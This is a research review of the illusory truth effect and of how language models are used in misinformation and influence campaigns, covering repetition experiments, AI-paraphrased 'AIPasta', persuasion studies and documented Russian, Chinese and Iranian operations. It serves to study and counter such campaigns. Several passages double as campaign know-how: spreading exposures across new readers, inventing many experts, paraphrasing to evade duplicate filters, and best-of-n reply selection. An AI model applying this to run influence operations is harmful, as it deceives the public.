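# The illusory truth effect and mass-produced AI misinformation

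## How repetition makes a claim seem true

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to judge a claim as truer if they have seen it before, whether or not it is true. Psychologists have studied it since 1977, mostly with trivia. It now also worries people outside psychology, because language models can write a great many versions of one falsehood at almost no cost, and people might then encounter it more often. Readers could mistake differently worded versions from different accounts for independent agreement and not notice that someone is running a campaign. That would help the campaigner, because heavy repetition by one obvious source can make readers suspicious. The different wording could also evade filters that look for duplicate text.

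All of this depends on what one more encounter with a claim does to the person who has it.

### The standard experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino ran the first experiment in 1977. They gave people a list of plausible statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"; it is a rodent), and asked how true each one seemed. The same people came back two and four weeks later, according to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later paper on the same effect for opinions. Each time they rated a mixture of old and new statements. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) recounts that ratings of the repeated statements rose from session to session, and the rise did not depend on whether a statement was true.

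Most experiments since then have two phases. In the exposure phase, participants read dozens of statements and do something undemanding with them, such as rating how interesting each one is. One of Hassan and Barber's statements was "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days", which is true but which few people know. In the test phase, minutes, days or weeks later, participants read a longer list, typically half old and half new, and rate the truth of each statement, often from 1 to 6. The experimenter swaps the lists between participants, so that the giraffe statement is old for some people and new for others. This ensures that old statements aren't rated truer simply because they were more believable to begin with. The illusory truth effect is the difference in average ratings between old and new statements.

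Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, catalogued 181 studies of this kind. Three-quarters used trivia, 85% showed each statement only once before the test, and only eight studies reworded the statement between the first showing and the test. They point out that outside the laboratory, a claim tends to be repeated in different words and by several sources. Most of the evidence therefore comes from conditions simpler than those of a propaganda campaign.

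### Why an earlier encounter would matter

The most common explanation is processing fluency, meaning how easy a statement feels to take in. Reading a sentence once makes it easier to read the second time. People notice the ease but not its source, and they treat it as a sign of truth. This habit is sensible in ordinary life, since a true statement usually turns up more often than any particular false alternative, but it misleads people when the ease comes from repetition alone.

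Two findings support this account. First, ease of processing seems to raise belief even without repetition. People rate statements as truer when the font is easy to read or the speaker is easy to understand. These are examples of perceptual fluency, which is how easily people process the look or sound of a statement. Conceptual fluency is how easily they process its meaning, and it could persist when the wording changes. Second, experimenters can reverse the effect by teaching participants to associate ease with falsehood.

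A newer explanation, the referential theory of Unkelbach and Rom, holds that a statement brings up a person's existing memories of the things it mentions. These memories may already be linked, as with "student" and "teacher", or mostly unlinked, as with "sailor" and "secretary". Reading a statement that joins two concepts strengthens the link between them. When the person sees the statement again, the memories are more coherent, and the person takes that coherence as a sign of truth. The two accounts are compatible, since a coherent network should also be easier to process. Under the referential theory, though, a second statement that relates the same things in a conflicting way should not seem truer because of the first, however familiar its words.

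### How large the effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current estimate of the effect's size, pooling 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Ye and colleagues express the effect as g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores; by convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. After correcting for bias, they estimate g at 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, ratings of new statements had a standard deviation of 0.67 on a six-point scale, so an effect of this size would have amounted to about a quarter of a point. The estimate applies to a single earlier exposure, because Ye and colleagues excluded studies that showed a statement more than once before the test.

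The correction was necessary because small studies in this literature report larger effects than big ones, and small studies with null results are scarce, as one would expect if researchers had left null results unpublished. Ye and colleagues modelled how the reported effects grow as studies get less precise, and used the model to estimate what a very precise study would find. They warn that this method becomes less accurate when studies differ as much as these do. Henderson and colleagues had already found that 96% of the 129 studies reporting an overall test of the effect detected it, a suspiciously high rate given how small many of the samples were. By comparison, only 44% of registered reports in psychology, which journals accept before anyone knows the results, support their hypothesis.

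Older papers also often omit data that a meta-analysis needs. More than a third of the 366 effect sizes lacked standard deviations, so Ye and colleagues had to fill these in from the other studies. Their estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on how they did this. Henderson's team abandoned a planned meta-analysis because of the same problem. There is little doubt that the effect exists, since it keeps appearing in preregistered experiments, but the estimate of its size is not reliable to the second decimal place.

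The effect also varies widely around the average. Adding up the variance that Ye and colleagues report within and between studies gives a standard deviation of about 0.45 for the underlying effects, which is larger than the average effect. Some set-ups produce no effect and others produce twice the average. This is partly because some of the pooled experiments marked statements as false, or had people judge their truth, at the first exposure. But together, all the features the team coded account for only about 37% of the variation between studies.

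Repetition had a smaller effect on items presented as social media news headlines, which matters a good deal for misinformation. The effect size (g) for these items was 0.17, with a confidence interval just above zero (0.01 to 0.34), compared with 0.41 for standard statements, mostly trivia and general knowledge. Ye and colleagues suggest that the headline studies did not choose their items for ambiguity, and that a news format may make readers more wary.

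An experiment with conspiracy theories supports the first of these suggestions. An earlier study by Béna and colleagues found that repetition had about four times as large an effect on trivia as on conspiracy claims, but its participants also found the conspiracy claims less plausible from the start. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, paired each conspiracy claim with a false trivia statement that people found equally plausible, and tested 296 Americans. One repetition raised the average rating of conspiracy claims from 2.83 to 2.91 on a six-point scale, and that of trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. The difference between the two gains was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.061) but just significant in a secondary one, so plausibility probably explains much of the earlier gap. Both gains were small, with one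 repetition raising ratings of these mostly disbelieved statements by only about a tenth of a point.

### Whether knowing better helps

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repetition raised belief in statements that contradicted what participants knew. Researchers had long assumed that repetition works only on people who do not know the answer, so that nobody who knows the Pacific is the largest ocean would come to believe it is the Atlantic by reading the claim twice.

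They also compared two models of how a person reaches a verdict. In the knowledge-first model, the person searches memory and finds the relevant fact with probability K. If the search succeeds, fluency plays no part. If it fails, the person answers "true" because the statement feels fluent, with probability F, or else guesses "true" with probability G. In the fluency-first model the order is the other way round, and a person who feels the fluency never consults memory at all. For a false statement, the chance of the answer "true" is:

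- knowledge first: (1 − K) × (F + (1 − F) × G)
- fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose that nearly everyone knows a statement is false (K = 0.95), that people who guess answer "true" half the time (G = 0.5), and that repetition raises the chance of relying on fluency (F) from 0.1 to 0.2. The share of "true" answers then rises from 2.8% to 3% under the knowledge-first model, and from 12% to 22% under the fluency-first model. The 2015 data favoured the fluency-first model, and in many later papers researchers took this to mean that knowledge offers little defence.

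That conclusion now looks too strong. Shechter and Klauer (2025) showed in *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* that different values of F and G in the original knowledge-first model produced identical predictions, so no data could determine their values. The model also assumed that people recognise a falsehood as easily as a truth. With both problems fixed, the two models did about equally well on seven existing data sets, so those data could not show which model was right. The "known" falsehoods in the older experiments were also not very well known, since the 2015 norms counted a falsehood as known if 60% of people got it right.

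Shechter and Klauer then tested falsehoods that hardly anyone would accept, because the models' predictions differ most for these. They gave 198 people a mix of true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible ones. Repetition had its smallest effect on the implausible falsehoods (an effect size of 0.17, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for truths), and only the knowledge-first model fitted the answers. In a second experiment, 126 German students read a helpful hint just before some statements, such as a reminder that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not, and an irrelevant fact before the others. The helpful hints made the students much more accurate but did not shrink the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted the answers better than its rival, but this time neither model fitted well.

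Firm knowledge seems to protect people only partly, since repetition made even the implausible falsehoods seem slightly more true. In *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) also found gains at every level of plausibility. They attribute the smaller gains at the extremes to the way ratings work. When almost everyone already answers "definitely false", a slight softening of opinion rarely changes the rating.

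Conviction seems to protect people from this effect less than knowledge does. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024), Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues showed people who accept climate science a set of claims, some in line with climate science and some with climate scepticism. Fifteen minutes later, they rated the sceptical claims they had already seen as truer than new ones, by roughly half a point on a six-point scale. They still rated the scientific claims as truer overall. The samples were small (47 and 110 people in the main analyses), but the second experiment replicated the result of the first.

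No one has found a type of person who is reliably immune to the effect, and even professional fact-checkers show it. Some studies link its strength to age or to how much people enjoy deliberating, while others find no link. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026) attribute much of this confusion to poor measurement in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*. If each participant rates L repeated and L new statements, the reliability of that person's score is γ² / (γ² + 2/L), where γ is the size of the real differences between people relative to the noise in a single rating. With a γ of 0.3 and twenty statements of each kind, reliability would be only 0.47. A real correlation with a personality trait would then look about a third weaker than it is, and a small study could easily miss it.

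### What further repetitions add

A campaign with unlimited text can repeat a claim many times, and Hassan and Barber tested how much the extra repetition adds. Their participants read trivia statements online, some once and others up to 9 times (Experiment 1) or up to 27 times (Experiment 2). A week later they rated how true those statements and some new ones seemed. In Experiment 1, new statements averaged 3.76 and repeated ones 4.49. Hassan and Barber used only true statements, partly to avoid leaving anyone with false beliefs.

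Fazio, Pillai and Patel (2022), in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, spread the repetitions over days instead of a single session. They texted 435 Americans five trivia statements a day for 15 days, some true and some false, and on day 16 asked how true the statements were. Counting this final survey, participants saw each key statement between 1 and 16 times. The last column of the table gives the averages implied by their fitted curve for true and false statements combined.

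| Earlier exposures | Experiment 1 (51 people) | Experiment 2 (57 people) | Text messages (435 people, fitted curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 | 3.84 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 | 4.09 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – | 4.34 |
| 5 | 4.49 | – | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – | 4.59 |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 | – |
| 15 | – | – | 4.84 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 | – |
| 27 | – | 4.87 | – |

In both papers, belief follows the logarithm of the number of exposures more closely than the number itself. Each doubling of exposures raises belief by about the same amount, so each additional exposure adds less than the one before. In Hassan and Barber's second experiment, one exposure raised belief by 0.62 of a point, while going from 9 to 27 raised it by 0.09, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Their participants completed as many as 443 trials in over an hour, and boredom may have affected the results. The text-message study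 does not have that problem, and its increases in belief also shrank as exposures accumulated.

The gains can still add up to a substantial effect. Participants in the text-message study rated true statements 0.93 of a point higher than false ones, and repetition raised both ratings equally. According to the fitted curve, a false statement seen 16 times was about as credible as a true one seen once. The statements were trivia about capitals and composers, on which few people had firm views.

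The reason the curve bends is less clear. Fazio, Pillai and Patel simulated their experiment with a standard computer model of memory. In the model, each encounter with a statement leaves a partial copy in memory, and more copies make the statement more familiar. The simulation reproduced the curve when later encounters left poorer copies, as they would if people paid less attention to what they had already read, but not when every copy was equally good. They present this as one possible mechanism, which still needs a direct test.

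A simple formula shows what such a curve implies for a campaign. Let

belief = a + b ln(n + 1),

where n is the number of earlier exposures, ln is the natural logarithm, a is the rating of a new statement and b measures how strongly repetition works. The text-message study implies a b of about 0.36, and the first and last rows of Hassan and Barber's two experiments give 0.40 and 0.37. Now suppose a campaign can pay for a thousand exposures:

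- Spread over 1,000 people, one each, they raise each person's belief by b ln 2, or 0.693b. The total gain is about 693b.
- Aimed at 10 people, a hundred each, they raise each person's belief by b ln 101, or 4.62b. The total gain is about 46b.

Spreading the exposures yields fifteen times as much. The reason is that a first exposure adds 0.693b while a tenth adds only 0.095b.

This curve is simplified, since it gives everyone the same b and extends to a hundred exposures, far more than any in the table. If anything, it understates the advantage of spreading, because in both of Hassan and Barber's experiments the first exposure had a larger effect than the formula predicts and later ones had a smaller effect. Adding up rating points is also a crude measure of success. With b at 0.36, the thousand people each move by a quarter of a point and the ten each move by about 1.7 points, so a campaign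 that needs a handful of people to act on a belief might prefer the ten. But extra volume shifts a population's opinion far more by reaching people who have not yet seen the claim than by repeating it to those who have. A language model makes the extra text cheap to produce, but someone still has to get it in front of new readers.

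## Whether rewording and many apparent sources add to the effect

If repeating a claim to the same readers soon does little to increase their belief, a campaign might try to make each repetition more effective by varying the wording and the accounts that post it. Whether this would work depends on why repetition increases belief.

If people trust a repeated claim because its words have become easier to read (perceptual fluency), identical wording should work best. If they trust it because its meaning has become easier to grasp (conceptual fluency), or if the referential theory is right, the wording should not matter as long as the idea stays the same. The number of people repeating the claim should not matter under any of these three explanations. But if readers treat repetition as a sign of social consensus, different wordings from different people should work better than one person posting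 the same sentence repeatedly.

### Headlines repeated three times

In *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* (2024), Pillai and Fazio tested these predictions in three experiments with 718 Americans. They collected 36 true news stories, each with four headlines from different outlets. One story's headlines included "Cocaine found in banana shipment part of drug deal gone bad" and "'Cocaine bananas' accidentally shipped to grocers in bungled drug deal".

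In Experiment 1, participants saw 24 of the stories three times each, with either the same headline every time or three different ones, and rated how interesting each headline was. Immediately afterwards, they rated the truth of all 36 stories on a six-point scale. For stories whose wording had varied, they rated a new, fourth version. Experiment 2 kept the wording constant and showed a photograph of the person who had shared the headline beside it, with either the same person all three times or three different people. Experiment 3 combined the two, so that either one person repeated the same headline or three people each worded it differently.

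| What varied | People | New headlines | Repeated, same each time | Repeated, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (Experiment 1) | 262 | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.81 |
| People sharing (Experiment 2) | 229 | 3.66 | 3.81 | 3.79 |
| Both (Experiment 3) | 227 | 3.64 | 3.81 | 3.82 |

Repetition raised the ratings in every experiment, but variety made no detectable difference. Pillai and Fazio had expected identical wording to raise ratings more in Experiment 1. They calculated that the data from each experiment were 8 to 12 times more likely if variety has no effect than if it has one. Experiment 3 was the most likely to show a benefit from variety, and the upper limit of its confidence interval was an advantage of 0.08 of a point, less than half the increase from repetition.

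Two real effects could have cancelled out in Experiment 1 if identical wording was easier to read but varied wording looked more like agreement. Experiment 2 makes this less likely. It always used identical wording, so nothing should have masked a benefit from extra people, yet no such benefit appeared.

For consensus to affect belief, readers have to remember how many people shared a claim, take that number as a sign of agreement, and take the agreement as a sign of truth. Participants in Experiment 2 remembered the number poorly, even though Pillai and Fazio had asked them to pay attention to who shared each headline. On average, they later guessed that 1.92 people had shared the headlines that came from one person and that 2.11 had shared those that came from three. Even the third of participants who remembered best believed both kinds of headline equally.

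Participants do not seem to have inferred wider agreement from their memory of how many people had shared a headline. In Experiment 3, they estimated what percentage of social media users would believe each headline. The average was 56.2% for new headlines, 60.0% for those that one person had repeated and 59.9% for those that three people had shared. Repetition therefore raised perceived consensus, but the number of people sharing a headline made no difference. One reason may be that participants did not see sharing as endorsement. When Pillai and Fazio asked why people had shared the headlines, only 11.5% of participants answered that the sharers believed them or thought them accurate.

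Other experiments also suggest that rewording does not weaken the effect. Ye and colleagues found an average effect (g) of 0.63 when the test statement paraphrased the earlier one and 0.36 when the two were identical. The figure for paraphrases rests on only 16 effect sizes, compared with 350 for verbatim repetition, and its confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 0.91. The difference between paraphrased and verbatim repetition was not significant (p = .237) after Ye and colleagues adjusted for the other differences they had coded between the two sets of experiments.

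### When readers see more than three posts

Three exposures may be too few for variety to add to the effect. A reader who sees a claim three times among dozens of unrelated items has little chance to notice whether the same person made it each time. Pillai and Fazio suggest that consensus may be easier to track when a claim appears more often.

In principle, many independent sources should count for far more than one source repeated many times. If an expert is twice as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one, one endorsement doubles the odds that the claim is true. Ten experts who reach their views independently multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, while ten posts citing the same expert only double them.

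People do not reason this way when they have seen only a few posts. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) found that several articles citing one expert convinced readers as much as several articles citing different experts, a result called the illusion of consensus. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) suspected that readers assume different experts rely on the same data. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* describes their experiments. When the researchers told readers that the experts had used different data and methods, several experts became more convincing than one. They found the same with opinion polls for a fictional election. But readers still gave some weight to repeated citations of one source. The claim may have grown familiar, or readers may have assumed that every outlet cited the same expert because that expert was the best qualified.

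In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people a longer series of mock social media posts about genetically modified crops, a subject on which most adults have no strong opinion. Everyone started with one post in favour and one against, then read three rounds of three posts that all took the same side. After each round they rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100. For one group, every post on that side cited the same expert. For the other, each post cited a different expert. The wording and the news outlet changed from post to post in both groups.

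Confidence rose about equally in the two groups until the end of the first round, when participants had read four posts on the favoured side. It then levelled off in the group that kept seeing the same expert, but kept rising to the tenth post in the group that saw new experts. This happened in the first experiment, where 132 people read posts in favour of the crops, and in a preregistered second experiment, where 146 people read posts against them. The evidence that the groups diverged was moderate in the first experiment and strong in the second.

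Both groups read reworded posts from many outlets, but confidence kept rising only in the group where each post seemed to give a new expert's judgement. Rewording and extra outlets therefore cannot explain the difference. A campaign would probably gain more by inventing ten experts than by having ten accounts rephrase one expert's judgement.

However, the experiment made the pattern unusually easy to notice. The posts came one after another on a single subject, and the researchers excluded 35 people who failed a memory check. Someone scrolling through a mixed feed would probably notice less. Not everyone uses the information, either. In an experiment by Alister and colleagues, described by Connor Desai and colleagues, only 23% of participants consistently gave more weight to different experts than to a single one.

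Repeating an openly persuasive message can backfire. In *Again and again (and again)*, Koch (2017) reviewed experiments on repeated persuasive messages and found that attitudes most often improve at first and then get worse. Researchers usually attribute the decline to reactance, the resistance people feel when they sense that someone is trying to push them. Koch and Zerback (2013) argued that heavy repetition can also reduce a statement's credibility by making it look like an attempt to persuade. In *Effects of message repetition and negativity on credibility judgments and political attitudes*, Ernst, Kühne and Wirth (2017) found a similar backlash against political posters, but only when the posters were negative.

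Trivia does not seem to provoke this reaction. Truth ratings in Hassan and Barber's experiments had not fallen even after 27 exposures, presumably because nobody seems to have anything to gain from repeating trivia. A political campaign does, and varied wording might make readers slower to realise this.

### A direct test with posts from two real campaigns

Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested whether AI paraphrasing gives a campaign this advantage. They took examples of "CopyPasta", messages that many accounts post in nearly identical words, from two American campaigns of 2020. #StopTheSteal claimed that the presidential election had been stolen, and #Plandemic claimed that a group of elites was using the coronavirus to gain money and power. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, paraphrase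 the messages into what they called "AIPasta". The paraphrases had a 44% more varied vocabulary than the copies and stayed close to them in meaning.

In a 2024 experiment, 1,200 Americans read a page of posts about each campaign. Seven of the ten posts repeated a campaign message, in the same words for one group and paraphrased for another. Both versions appeared to come from the same number of sources, so the experiment tested only the effect of wording. A control group read other posts. Participants then rated how true the campaign's claims were, how many people they thought agreed with them, and how likely they would be to share a post.

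The table shows the estimated differences between the groups, with p-values in brackets. By convention, a p-value below .05 counts as significant.

| Outcome | Copies minus control | Paraphrases minus control | Paraphrases minus copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact claim (six-point scale) | 0.01 (.939) | 0.13 (.091) | 0.11 (.095) |
| Perceived consensus on the broad narrative | 1.20 (.112) | 1.73 (.022) | 0.53 (.487) |
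| Willingness to share | −0.19 (< .001) | −0.06 (.341) | 0.08 (.075) |

Neither version significantly raised belief in the exact claim, in a related claim or in the campaign's broader story. The posts may still have had an effect. The confidence interval for the effect of paraphrases on belief in the exact claim runs from −0.02 to 0.29. The effect Bowes and Fazio found for a single repetition of a conspiracy claim, about 0.1 points, is well within that range.

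The results do not show that paraphrases raise perceived consensus more than copies do. Paraphrases raised it significantly compared with the control group and copies did not, but the two estimates, 1.73 and 1.20, are close together and both uncertain. Testing whether paraphrasing adds something requires comparing the two groups directly, and a difference as large as 0.53 could easily have arisen by chance.

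That comparison also doesn't show that the two versions are equally effective. Before the experiment, Dash and colleagues wrote down two rival predictions: that paraphrases would raise perceived consensus more than copies, or that both would raise it about equally. They took the non-significant difference as support for the second. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.96 to 2.02, so paraphrases could be slightly worse than copies at creating an appearance of agreement, or a good deal better.

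The clearest result was that people who had seen the copies were less willing to share one of them than people in the control group. Dash and colleagues suggest that the repetition provoked reactance or that the post no longer seemed new. Paraphrases caused no significant drop, which would help a campaign that relies on its readers to spread its posts. Here too, though, the direct comparison between paraphrases and copies was not significant.

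Dash and colleagues also found that paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim 0.30 points more among Republicans than among Democrats (p = .046). Republicans in the control group already believed these claims much more, averaging 3.93 against 2.01 for Democrats. But the researchers had not planned this analysis. They tested whether party and prior familiarity changed the effects on each outcome, and reported only the significant results. With that many tests, one or two would probably come out just under .05 by chance, so the finding needs a new experiment to confirm it.

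The design may have hidden a real effect on belief, and Dash and colleagues give several reasons:

- **Few people found the claims plausible.** Belief in the exact claims averaged only 2.48 out of 6, and repetition tends to work best on statements that people are unsure about.
- **Participants had no new claims for comparison.** They judged only the repeated claims, which therefore could not stand out as easier to process than new ones. Earlier research suggests that the effect can disappear under these conditions.
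- **Many participants may have known the claims for years.** Both campaigns dated from 2020. On the curve from the text-message study, seven exposures add about three-quarters of a point for someone who has never met a claim, but only a tenth of a point for someone who has already met it 20 times.
- **All the repetition happened in one sitting.** Spacing the repetitions out over time has a larger effect on belief, and real campaigns can run for months.

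For the last of these reasons, Dash and colleagues think their results are probably a lower bound. But other features of the experiment could have exaggerated the effects. Participants were asked to read the posts, while people on social media scroll past many of them, and the researchers describe seven repetitions in ten posts as exaggerated.

A newer model would write more natural paraphrases than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but this alone may not increase the effect much. Pillai and Fazio took their paraphrases from news outlets, and those raised belief no more than identical headlines did. A newer model might matter more if it invented new experts, witnesses or evidence for the same claim. Dash and colleagues did not test this, because their paraphrases only restated the original message.

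Paraphrasing may do more to keep a campaign online than to make it convincing. X, formerly Twitter, has announced that it would suppress low-quality posts with duplicate or similar content. Dash and colleagues expect such filters to miss many paraphrases, but they did not test this. They tested several detectors of AI-written text, and most did little better than chance at telling the paraphrases from the copied posts. A campaign that escapes removal can reach more people, and Pillai and Fazio's results suggest that rewording its claims would not make them less persuasive. Rewording might also make the claims harder to counter, since some research finds that a false claim is more difficult to correct after people have encountered it in several wordings.

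## How persuasive AI-written propaganda is and how widely it is seen

Rewording a campaign's posts may get them past filters for duplicate text. How much that helps the campaign depends on how persuasive the posts are and how many people see them.

### What one article can do

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues compared real propaganda with a language model's imitations. They took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert Russian or Iranian campaigns. For each one, they gave GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, a sentence or two containing its main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each topic, 18 in all.

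In December 2021, 8,221 American adults rated their agreement with the main points of four articles they had not read and two they had just read. One point was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall.

| What participants had read on the topic | Share agreeing with the main point |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
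| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from edited prompts | 46.4% |
| The best of three articles from edited prompts | 52.7% |

A little human help closed most of the gap. The remaining gap was no longer significant once the researchers either discarded the two articles that missed the point or gave GPT-3 better-written examples and a clear statement of the point. The last row probably overstates GPT-3's persuasiveness, because the researchers picked the best article on each topic by the agreement it produced in this same survey, and the highest of three averages is usually partly due to luck.

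Each participant read one article on a topic, once, so the experiment shows persuasion without repetition. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that several articles would persuade more people, but they did not test this. The experiments on repetition imply that each further article would have a smaller effect than the one before.

Participants also answered right after reading, and probably few of them had firm views on the subjects. This may be why one article raised agreement by 19 percentage points, while Dash and colleagues found that paraphrased posts about conspiracy theories from 2020 had no significant effect on belief.

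### Posts and conversations

Much stronger models have replaced GPT-3. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Most participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing the issue with a model instructed to change their mind.

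Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points (41%) more than its messages did, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points (52%). These figures imply that the messages alone moved opinion by about seven points. The 19 points in the GPT-3 experiment are not directly comparable, because that experiment measured the share of people who agreed rather than their average rating.

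The number of checkable factual claims a model made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence increased their effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, but also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

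The inaccurate claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Someone who optimises a model for persuasion could therefore spread falsehoods unintentionally.

Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, raising its effect from roughly 6 points to 9. They generated at least a dozen possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. A campaign could copy the method with freely available models, although the second model in this experiment was a version of GPT-4o.

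Studies from 2026 have extended this work to newer models and to behaviour. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared conversations with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, to short videos of human advocates. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI models tried to persuade people to sign real British petitions.

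But all these conversations took place inside surveys. In Hackenburg's study they lasted nine minutes on average, and the team doubts that many people would choose to argue about politics with a chatbot for that long. The seven-point figure is a better guide to the effect of a post in a feed, but only if people read all 200 words.

### What changed when a propaganda site adopted AI

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (January 2023), by researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, describes how language models might change who runs influence operations, how they run them and what they publish. Campaigns that no longer need many fluent writers would cost less, so more groups could afford them, and firms could sell them as a service. Existing groups could publish more and try tactics that used to take too much labour, such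 as conversing with people individually. Their text could also become more convincing to foreign readers and harder to trace.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied the website DCWeekly in *Generative propaganda*. The site posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation, which the BBC and Clemson University exposed in December 2023. Until September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and the Russian broadcaster RT. From 20 September, it published AI-rewritten stories, many based on Fox News articles. Some contained notes generated by the model, including one that named GPT-3 and others that described the political slant the operators had requested.

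After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months earlier in 2023. Wack and colleagues used those months as the baseline because output had dropped in the two months just before the switch, and comparing with those two months would have made the increase look larger.

A before-and-after comparison of one site cannot show that AI caused the increase, because the operators might have hired staff or received more money at the same time. Saved effort also doesn't fully explain the increase, since copying an article takes even less work than having a model rewrite it. The model may have helped more by giving the operators a wider range of usable material. It translated Russian articles, gave mainstream ones the desired slant and scored stories for importance.

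The articles' topics also changed. A classifier's average score for whether an article mentioned guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and its average score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and of Israel, which Hamas attacked that October.

Wack and colleagues also report that the site covered a wider range of topics, but their main measure doesn't quite show this, because it measures how much each article mixes topics. They used a computer model to estimate the share p of each article that belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when an article keeps to a single topic. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. A site that published one single-topic article on each of the 28 topics would score zero, despite its wide range. The wider set of outlets the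 site drew on is better evidence that its range grew.

The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten the site published before it started using AI and ten it published after. The earlier articles came from professional writers at established partisan outlets. Both kinds substantially raised agreement with the article's main point. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible either way.

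Wack and colleagues did not measure how many people read the rewritten articles, which probably served mainly to make the site look genuine. The site's known successes were about a dozen invented stories that its operators planted among those articles. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated one story's false claim that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts.

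### How large the audiences are

Most documented AI-assisted campaigns reached few people. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) compares the 2023 predictions with campaigns that Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, and others had exposed. AI had made these campaigns faster and larger, but the content was often poor, with garbled text and stiff synthetic presenters. CopyCop, a Russian-linked operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Some had nearly identical headlines and AI prompts accidentally left in the articles. CopyCop's posts attracted minimal engagement, although VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, judged its visibility very high.

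Campaigns that researchers catch may be clumsier than those they miss, so the record of known campaigns could make AI propaganda look less capable than it is. The record could also overstate the size of the typical audience if investigators pay more attention to campaigns that people notice.

AI companies can see what propagandists do with their models, sometimes before a campaign attracts any attention. OpenAI rates the campaigns it finds using the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. A campaign rates a one if it posts on a single platform and nobody outside the campaign picks up the posts. The scale measures how far a campaign spreads, not whether people believe it.

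Most of the ratings are low. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI rated their campaigns one and two. Another operation, Stop News, used an AI newsreader on YouTube and TikTok. By OpenAI's count, its 50 YouTube videos drew about 255,000 views, but its main X account had only 172 followers in August 2025.

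OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute. Its posts typically drew few views, though Telegram channels linked to the operation had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of category three. ChatGPT wrote the promotional posts, but the think tank's website relied mostly on plagiarism. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

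A Russian operation in Latin America did far better. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated it category five, the highest rating of any campaign it has disrupted. The operators ran a research centre whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these employees produced much of the centre's published material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, but also to fake leaked documents. Some of the claims of success come from the operators, who had reason to exaggerate.

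Propagandists also use models for planning. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes Iranian state propagandists using Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. Counting AI-written posts would miss this use.

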